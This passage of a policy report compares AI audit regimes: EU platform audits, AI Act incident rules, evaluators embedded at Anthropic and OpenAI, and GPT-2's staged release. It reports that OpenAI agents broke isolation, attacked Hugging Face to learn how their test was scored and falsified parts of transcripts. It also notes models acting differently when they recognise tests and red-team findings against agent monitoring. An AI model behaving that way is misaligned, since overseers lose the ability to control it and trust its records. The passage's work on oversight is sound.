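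Much of an AI audit nevertheless involves questions of fact, such as whether the company ran a test it had promised. A second team could check the answer from the same logs, or rerun the test on a saved copy of the model. These questions would be a sensible place for California to begin back-checks, and AB 1405 already requires auditors to keep the necessary documents for ten years.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. With many factories and many auditors, a random draw is unlikely to pair the same two again soon, but with five developers and three qualified auditors, the same pairs would recur often. The auditors may also not be interchangeable, since a team that understands biological weapons may know little about banking networks. Every back-check lets more outsiders see a developer's secrets.

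In an open letter described by Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators urge companies to admit several evaluation groups, give each the same access as their own safety staff, and let each decide what to publish. An evaluator would have less reason to soften a finding if a rival with the same access might report it anyway. The companies would still choose whom to admit, though, unless the state took over that decision.

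## The European Union: platform audits and the regulator's own tests

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to hire an outside auditor every year, much as Illinois will require of AI developers from 2028. The EU's AI Act does not require developers to hire an auditor, but since August 2026 a regulator has been able to test the most capable AI models itself. The platform audits are the more useful precedent for now, because companies have published two full rounds of reports and part of a third.

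### How a platform audit works

The Digital Services Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of them pays an auditor to check every year whether it meets the Act's duties. Some duties are simple, such as giving users a point of contact. Others require the company to identify and reduce "systemic risks" from its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

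An auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, must not charge a fee that depends on the result, and must not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). The platform must open its data and premises to the auditor, and confidentiality rules must not impair the audit. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

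The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will therefore also have to hire such an auditor, who will check its compliance with its duties as a search engine rather than with its promises about frontier models.

### What the auditors found

Most platforms failed their audits overall. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 negative opinions among the 23 second-round reports. For the first round, it puts the share of negative opinions at 84%, or 16 of 19, while Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative opinions.

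These totals sound worse than they are. One failed duty has usually been enough to make the overall opinion negative, and a platform has dozens of duties. If a platform had 80 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, its chance of passing them all would be 0.94^80, or less than 1%. KPMG's results for individual duties are more informative:

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
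|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The fall from 11% to 6% suggests that platforms fixed some of what the auditors had criticised. It is not strong evidence, because the second round included four new platforms and KPMG, which audits platforms itself, has an interest in showing that audits work. The counting is also uncertain, since Zornetta's table for the first round, which sorts the results differently, counts only about 3% of duties as breaches.

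The percentages above leave out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion. Zornetta's figures for the first round add up to about 110 such duties out of 1,300, or 8%. In nearly half of these, the Commission was already investigating the platform. In the rest, the auditor could not reach a conclusion, usually for lack of evidence.

Many of the failures were concrete and fixable. In the second round, 43% of reports reached a negative conclusion on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how they could contest the decision. Other auditors found that platforms handled complaints slowly or had gaps in their public archives of advertisements.

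Wikipedia's results are harder to interpret. It passed all 77 of its duties in the first round but had the highest share of negative opinions in the second, although the auditor was the same. KPMG counted a negative opinion on a whole article of the Act as a failure of every duty in it, which exaggerates the change. Even allowing for that, a reader can't tell how much of the difference came from changes at Wikipedia and how much came from changes in the audit.

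### Where auditors held back

The duties most like those in a frontier AI framework are in Articles 34 and 35, under which a platform assesses its own systemic risks and chooses how to reduce them. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that auditors in the first round mostly checked whether the paperwork existed and was consistent. For example, a platform must assess the risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but none of the three said a particular launch should have had an assessment.

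Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Their industry group advised that auditors should in many cases withhold an opinion on any duty the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared being sued if the Commission later disagreed with them. In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which were among the platforms the Commission had most reason to suspect.

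FTI Consulting, which audited X, ignored this advice. It was the only firm in that round to give negative opinions on the risk duties. It did so partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected those risks. X refused to carry out the recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating, and X's second report contained no negative opinion on any individual duty.

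This is an actual case of the rehiring problem that Californian evaluators describe. Albert points out that the Act does not require a company to keep its auditor and that other EU rules mandate rotation. But rotation has little benefit when a company replaces a critic with a firm that has a known policy of silence. FTI was not uniformly strict, either. It passed X on giving researchers access to public data, although the Commission had already brought preliminary charges on the same point.

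An auditor can also repeat a finding without persuading the company to change. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the third round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refuses to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would drive users to less safe sites.

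### Whether enforcement followed

According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, by December 2026 the Commission had made preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). It has since accepted Temu's corrective action plan, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

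The audits do not seem to have started many of these cases. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and against Meta in April 2024, months before platforms published the first audit reports. KPMG traces 15 investigations to the 58 requests for information that the Commission had sent by early 2026. In its rules for the audits, the Commission describes them as one source of information among several. An audit may still have helped to prove a case or persuaded a company to fix a fault before anyone investigated, but there is little public evidence of how often this happened.

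Enforcement has produced visible changes, though slowly. Meta has promised to let users reach its tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The Commission made the promise binding in November 2026, about two and a half years after it opened the case.

Fraud on Meta's platforms shows that annual risk assessments may do little to reduce misuse. In December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements, some of which use AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, and that the Commission considers the risk to have stayed largely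 the same over that period. Meta rejects the findings and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025.

A company that writes its own assessment can also miss its part in a problem. The Commission began investigating X in January 2026 after sexual images made with its AI tool Grok appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Scott and Jahangir found that X, in its assessment for 2026, treats such images mostly as a risk from AI content made elsewhere.

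### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act's rules for frontier models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building such a model. It must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. The developer must reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

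The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed. Under its safety chapter, a signatory submits a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it places the model on the EU market. The report describes the model, the evaluations and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. The developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

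The developer must update the report whenever something seriously undermines those reasons. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. The developer can file the report on the day of release, so the Code, like the American state laws, imposes no waiting period.

### What counts as a serious incident

The duty to report incidents has a gap that comes from the Act's history. Its drafters first wrote rules for AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use, and added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared. They never adapted the definition of a serious incident. As LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, an incident counts only if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

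- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, nobody was hurt and no machine was damaged. The only reportable harm that could plausibly apply was harm to "property", and LawAI observes that lawyers seem to read this as physical property. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. A fraud that emptied thousands of bank accounts might not be reportable either, unless it also broke a rule protecting fundamental rights.

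The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that treat a "serious cybersecurity breach" as a serious incident, and the Code contains similar wording. LawAI finds this reading persuasive, since reporting is meant to tell the regulator about dangers it would otherwise miss. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and neither text makes clear when a breach is serious or whether a near miss counts.

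It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. LawAI argues that OpenAI still had to report the attack because GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, also took part. If an unreleased model had acted alone, the duty to report would have been much less certain.

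OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. It did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI's choices show that a regulator relying on this definition may learn about one attack and not another. They don't prove that the law failed, because the RubyGems incident may have fallen outside the duty to report.

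LawAI suggests that regulators be more lenient with companies that report all their incidents, as aviation regulators are. This would encourage honesty about doubtful cases, but a company that wanted to hide an incident would still benefit from the vague definition.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and other information, and can fine a company just for refusing, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can get access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

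Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A company with a turnover of $500 million could be fined up to $15 million, fifteen times Illinois's maximum for a first violation.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has used any of these formal powers yet. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published before the powers took effect, the European Commission called "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and said that these talks would continue and perhaps intensify. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also expects the Office to use its formal powers only where talks fail to resolve a concern. Talks may get a safeguard repaired sooner than a legal case would, but outsiders can't judge them because the questions and answers are not public.

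### Hired auditor or regulator

A regulator has the clearer advantage in independence, because developers cannot replace the AI Office the way X could replace FTI. But the Commission faces political pressure, and it has more reason than a hired auditor to worry about a trade dispute. Albert attributes some of its caution over systemic risks to the expected reaction from American technology companies and the Trump administration.

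Neither accounting firms nor the AI Office has a clear advantage in expertise. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures, but Zornetta doubts that they know enough about moderating content, and measuring whether a model can help to make a pathogen is even further from accounting. The AI Office can hire specialists if it has the money. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The power to appoint outside experts could help, since the Office could choose the same specialists that developers now hire.

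The regulator could be faster, because it need not wait for a yearly audit. It also has a secure channel for whistleblowers, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, so an employee could alert it in the week of a bad decision. But the platform cases suggest that it takes years to get from suspicion to a penalty. The Commission took two years to fine X for breaching its transparency duties. Some legal scholars cited by LawAI also think that developers must comply from the start of development but that enforcement has to wait until launch. If they are right, the AI Office probably cannot force a developer to submit to a test before launch, when a delay could still prevent harm.

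### Cost and trade secrets

Cost is an obvious objection to both regimes. Platform auditors must give "reasonable assurance", which means they are confident enough to state that the information is materially correct. Some participants in the Commission's consultation on the audit rules preferred "limited assurance", under which an auditor reports only that they found no sign of a material error. That would be cheaper, but it would also make it easier to approve a company after a less thorough check. The expense is hardest to justify for Wikipedia, a nonprofit project that must undergo the same kind of audit as Google's services. The objection is weaker for frontier developers, which already spend enormous sums on training, and taxpayers cover part of the cost when a regulator runs its own tests.

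Developers have a better case on trade secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies about the risks of letting outsiders examine a model. The risks it lists include theft of the weights, reconstruction of a model's capabilities from what an evaluator learns, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the work is over. Google supported the project, which dealt with private evaluators rather than regulators, but officials' passwords could be stolen and misused too.

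They recommend giving evaluators only the access a test needs, and only for as long as the test takes. The AI Office could begin by sending prompts to a model as a customer would, which exposes few secrets, and ask for the weights or training records only if the answers left an important question open. A developer would have difficulty objecting to the first step on trade-secret grounds, since it sells the same access to the public.

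## Evaluators working inside AI companies

The most ambitious proposals for AI audits place outside evaluators inside the company, where they can read its records and talk to its staff throughout the year. A regulator that can only send prompts to a model learns no more than a paying customer could. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit evaluators of this kind. By December, Anthropic had kept much of its promise, and OpenAI had kept rather less of its own.

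### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues published a detailed plan for deeper audits in January 2026, before either company had made its promise. By their definition, a frontier AI auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". They want auditors to cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

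The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, because a three-week check cannot support the same conclusions as a permanent presence. The levels do not rate how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
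|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test a model through its ordinary interface and read a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Repeat some of the company's own tests, read decision records and interview staff | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
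| AAL-3, high | Several years | Inspect every model's inner workings, monitor continuously and examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Check hardware and tamper-evident logs, and inspect sites without warning | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor of the imagined developer whose model could find unknown software flaws might attack the model for three weeks and report how well its safeguards held, but would mostly accept the company's account of everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun some of the developer's tests and check internal records to see whether managers had followed the release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor would review the decision while managers were making it. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant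 to convince even a party that expects the company to cheat, such as a rival government.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, but that even with prompt investment, AAL-3 would take until early 2027 and AAL-4 until late 2027. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, so they know the work well but also have a professional interest in seeing more of it done.

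The Illinois Act does not specify a level, and an auditor could probably satisfy it with something close to AAL-1. A company might prefer that because, according to very uncertain estimates, an AAL-2 audit would cost at least as much as the maximum penalty in Illinois for a first failure to have any audit.

### Why a test of one model is not enough

An auditor who tests only a company's best-known model can mislead people about the company, even if the results are accurate. Developers keep many models, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Tests of OpenAI's public models would not have covered the internal research model that, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was mainly responsible for the July attack.

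Brundage and colleagues describe other ways an audit can miss risks. A developer can add a tool or loosen a filter after the test without changing the underlying model. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm inside software that links many of its actions together. And a company may guard its public service well but store its weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

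They therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and management as well as models. Computing records might reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned. Interviews might show who wrote a safety document and under what pressure, which would help an auditor decide how far to trust it.

They also propose that each audit certificate list the assumptions behind it, such as the model version and safeguard settings, and lapse when one changes. This would solve part of the timing problem with yearly audits. But they acknowledge that experts do not yet agree on how large a change should trigger a new review. If the threshold were too low, a developer that updated its systems every week would never hold a valid certificate.

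### METR's six days at OpenAI

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed in the post. The Hugging Face attack a month later led to a more open arrangement.

At the end of July, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research work on its premises to investigate the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credit for running OpenAI's models.

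The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of these joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. The evidence for this motive was in the agents' written reasoning, so an outsider without access could hardly have established it. The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which should worry any auditor who relies on a company's logs.

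OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice, for six days in all. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the team pointed out that these might be incomplete. On the third visit, the team received a much wider set. To check it, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Until that visit, they had also mistaken one agent's name for a phase of a project.

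The investigation examined agents and was not an audit of OpenAI. The agreed questions did not include whether the company's safeguards had been adequate, whether its planned fixes would work, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The team could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from accessing. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents.

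There was also far too much for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that these agents made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time, and that other mistakes probably remain.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR says that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report points out. METR knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. It says that this affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Californian evaluators describe much the same pressure.

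### What Anthropic promised and delivered

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making outside evaluators' access permanent, in an essay that also called for pacing AI development. According to the Indian Express, Amodei promised the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They would check whether the company followed its stated practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.

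A METR team had begun working at Anthropic with employee-level access by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

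Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

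SecureBio's review is the clearest example of an outsider at either company studying how people might use a model to cause harm. METR and the evaluators at OpenAI mostly study misalignment, meaning whether models act against their developers' intentions. So at Anthropic, the outside experts on weapons have weaker rights than the outside experts on misalignment, although the company says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access after the review.

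On 5 November METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, summarises them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. An audit of a company against its own commitments should produce findings like these, and Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions.

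Readers cannot check the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had announced narrow redactions in October, but for this report it could redact any non-public information. It said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a legitimate concern, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator.

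### Where OpenAI fell short

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. The company announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
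- METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The agreements contain some protections for evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes another term that lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

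The restrictions on talking to staff are more troubling. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and that Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

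Mowshowitz concludes that this access is nothing like an employee's. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. The ostensible reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information in an outside collaboration. All three researchers consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. They may have a grievance against OpenAI, but the terms support their complaint. The dismissals, justified or not, may also make remaining staff more careful about what they tell evaluators.

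OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a longer project with Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027. No law requires either company to admit evaluators, since California has so far only studied making embedded evaluators compulsory. The companies also choose whom to let in. In September, Anthropic promised wide-ranging access to the organisation that had reviewed the OpenAI incident. On the same day, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing.

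### How much can six people read?

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get teams of examiners and procedures established over decades. Krell argues that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents.

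Evaluators who read a random sample of a company's documents can miss evidence of a broken safety promise. If the promise has left traces in ten documents and the evaluators read 5% of all the documents, the chance that they read none of the ten is about 0.95^10, or 60%. Reading four times as much, or 20%, lowers the chance to about 11%.

An employee who tells evaluators to look at the emails from the first week of April may be more useful than months of random sampling. This is why private conversations with staff are so valuable, and why letting the company choose whom evaluators meet weakens the arrangement. Anthropic's terms are better on this point because the company encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

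Hiring more evaluators will take time. METR says in its updates that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to find enough researchers (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*).

Even a small team can check a company much more often than Illinois will require. METR published at least seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, monitoring and risk reports between March and early November 2026. In one of them, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found weaknesses. Neither exercise required the company to stop work on its models.

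### When a model recognises a test

Outsiders can also test released models repeatedly without permission, but they cannot test unreleased ones. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research and OpenAI found in joint work. A good test result is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use, and repeating the test does not solve this because the model may recognise it every time. Evaluators need to compare test results with records of what models do in everyday work, and for unreleased models only the developer has those records. Apollo's project at OpenAI includes such a comparison, since it covers models' behaviour during internal use as well as in tests.

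## GPT-2: a staged release to watch for misuse

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and looked for signs of misuse before each larger release. It wanted to learn what outsiders would do with the model, which tests inside a company cannot show. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, still treats this release as the standard case of managing a model's risks through timing.

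GPT-2 was a text generator that could extend an opening sentence into several coherent paragraphs. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it held back the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as automated spam, false news and fake accounts. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a 2019 online discussion of the decision, reproduces the company's reasoning. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew other researchers could build a copy, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks.

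### Four sizes in nine months

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published to help researchers |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing the model |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from the larger versions and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | A model agreement for sharing unreleased models with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

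The larger versions wrote more convincingly, so misuse of a smaller one could serve as a warning. If spammers had started using the 355-million-parameter version in June, OpenAI could have expected worse from the next version and withheld it. In August OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding by one of its research partners, might still change its plan to release the largest. It did not say how much misuse would be enough. Because every version had open weights, OpenAI could not withdraw one after releasing it, even if it cancelled the next release.

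OpenAI looked for misuse mainly by reading public online forums, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019). The company found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but the discussion had died down by May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. By November it had seen discussion of spam and phishing but no code, instructions or actual cases, and it concluded that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

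### What the partners measured

OpenAI also gave four research institutions access to the full model before its release. They studied how people could misuse GPT-2, which OpenAI could not have learned from forum posts.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI took the small final gain as a reason to release the largest version. By the same measure, releasing the 774-million version in August had been the riskier step. In an earlier Cornell experiment, 72% of one group found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, so the experiment did not measure the model working alone. That may have made it more realistic, since a propagandist would also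 discard bad drafts.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed that an extremist group could misuse GPT-2 this way, but not that any had.

Detection went less well. OpenAI's best detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, but in August the company had estimated that a working system might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The difference matters because people write most text. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 come from GPT-2, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 9,500 of the synthetic posts but also 49,500 human ones, so about five of every six flagged posts are human. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag only 990 human posts.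 OpenAI also acknowledged that publishing its detector would help people evade it.

### The copies

By August, before the November release, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington cooperated by staging or limiting the release of their own models.

Connor Leahy, a student, announced in June that he had copied the full model and would release it on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours and €600–800, and Google had provided free computing for training. He invited people to change his mind. An hour's conversation with OpenAI's researchers did not persuade him. He later accepted the argument that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. By then he had also learned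 that his copy was worse than the smallest GPT-2. He withheld it anyway, partly because releasing it might have saved someone else computing time on a better one, as he explains in *Addendum*.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did release their copy. They had no previous experience with language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the value of the computing at about $50,000 and report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard datasets. They published the weights in August, more than two months before OpenAI did, so for the rest of that time OpenAI's delay withheld little from anyone who knew where to find the copy.

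They justified publishing by arguing that many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text from such models. The first argument is strong, but the second is weaker because even OpenAI's detector fell far short of what a website would need.

### Was the danger real?

Many commentators in 2019 dismissed the staged release as a publicity stunt. After the Brown students published their copy of GPT-2, Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* presented the copy as a challenge to OpenAI's approach. Outsiders had difficulty judging who was right because only partners OpenAI chose could test the largest version. The Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success.

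*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, suggests having a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, decide who gets early access. Auditors given access would then have less reason to fear losing it over an unflattering finding.

The absence of observed misuse does not settle the argument either. How much it proves depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse if it happened. Suppose there was an even chance that somebody was misusing GPT-2, and call the probability that OpenAI would have noticed *d*. After the company looked and found nothing, the chance that somebody was misusing it would be:

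(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*)

The chance falls from 50% to about 9% if OpenAI would have noticed misuse nine times out of ten, but only to 47% if it would have noticed one time in ten. *d* may have been high for a teenager boasting on a forum, but it was probably close to zero for a government propaganda office running the model on its own computers. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state actors are harder to monitor, and OpenAI wrote that it could not be aware of all threats.

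The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 was not yet good enough to be worth misusing on a large scale. OpenAI expected more misuse once such models became more reliable and coherent. Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later joined Anthropic, looked back on it in a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He compares forecasting AI risks to trading shares, because a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison notes that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

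The nine months produced the partner studies and a precedent that several other laboratories followed. But the staged release had a basic weakness as a way of observing misuse, because OpenAI gave people a model to run on their own machines and then had to search the internet for signs of what they had done with it.

### From forums to customer accounts

Most of the strongest models now run on their developers' computers, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore read the requests, close an account or withdraw the model, as Commey points out, unless the weights leak. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

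Several developers now publish threat intelligence reports, which describe misuse they have found on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released on 10 September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Much of what OpenAI had worried about in 2019 was now happening:

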